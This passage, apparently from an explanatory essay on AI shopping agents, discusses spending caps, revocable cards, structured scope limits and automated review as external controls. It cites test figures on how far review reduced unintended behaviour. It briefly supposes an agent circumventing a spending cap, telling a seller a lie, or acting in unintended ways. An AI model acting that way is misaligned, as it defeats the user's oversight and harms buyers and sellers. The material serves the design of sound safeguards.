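A supplier can train a model to follow all these rules, or build some of them into software that the model can't change. Software is clearly better for spending limits, because planted text can't change a fixed cap.

OpenAI's rules already allow for external limits. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in structured fields for the maximum cost, the latest time and the permitted tools, so the platform can check and enforce it. External limits also fit the Mills Review's call for authority that is bounded, revocable and verifiable. Ana can cancel a virtual card, and a shop can verify a signed limit, but neither can inspect what a model learned in training.

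A $200 limit per order would still allow five orders costing $1,000 in total, so the agent also needs a limit for the whole task. A cap can also be too tight. If delivery costs $12, the $189 headphones come to $201 and the card declines the payment. The agent should then ask Ana about the extra dollar rather than give up or look for a way around the cap.

A cap also limits the size of a mistake without preventing it. If the seller had charged Ana $165 like everyone else, the headphones and the $29 warranty would have cost $194, and the cap would have allowed the warranty. A fixed list of permitted items, like AP2's, could block it. But a spending limit can't detect a clause that gives up a legal right, or a lie the agent has just told the seller, because spotting either one requires a capable model.

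An automatic review of the agent's actions can add another check. In OpenAI's test of computer use, a feature called Auto-Review reduced unintended behaviour from 22% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 2.4% to 1.8% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Tenten. Astra did better without the review than Sol did with it. A supplier has good reason to use both a stronger model and a review, and to keep the spending cap in place because some unintended behaviour still gets through.

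The supplier must also choose the starting limits, which many users will never change. A supplier that earns commission on purchases has a reason to set them high. A safer default would require approval for every purchase until the user sets a limit. Ana could start with $50 for groceries and raise it to $200 after seeing what the agent buys in its first few orders.
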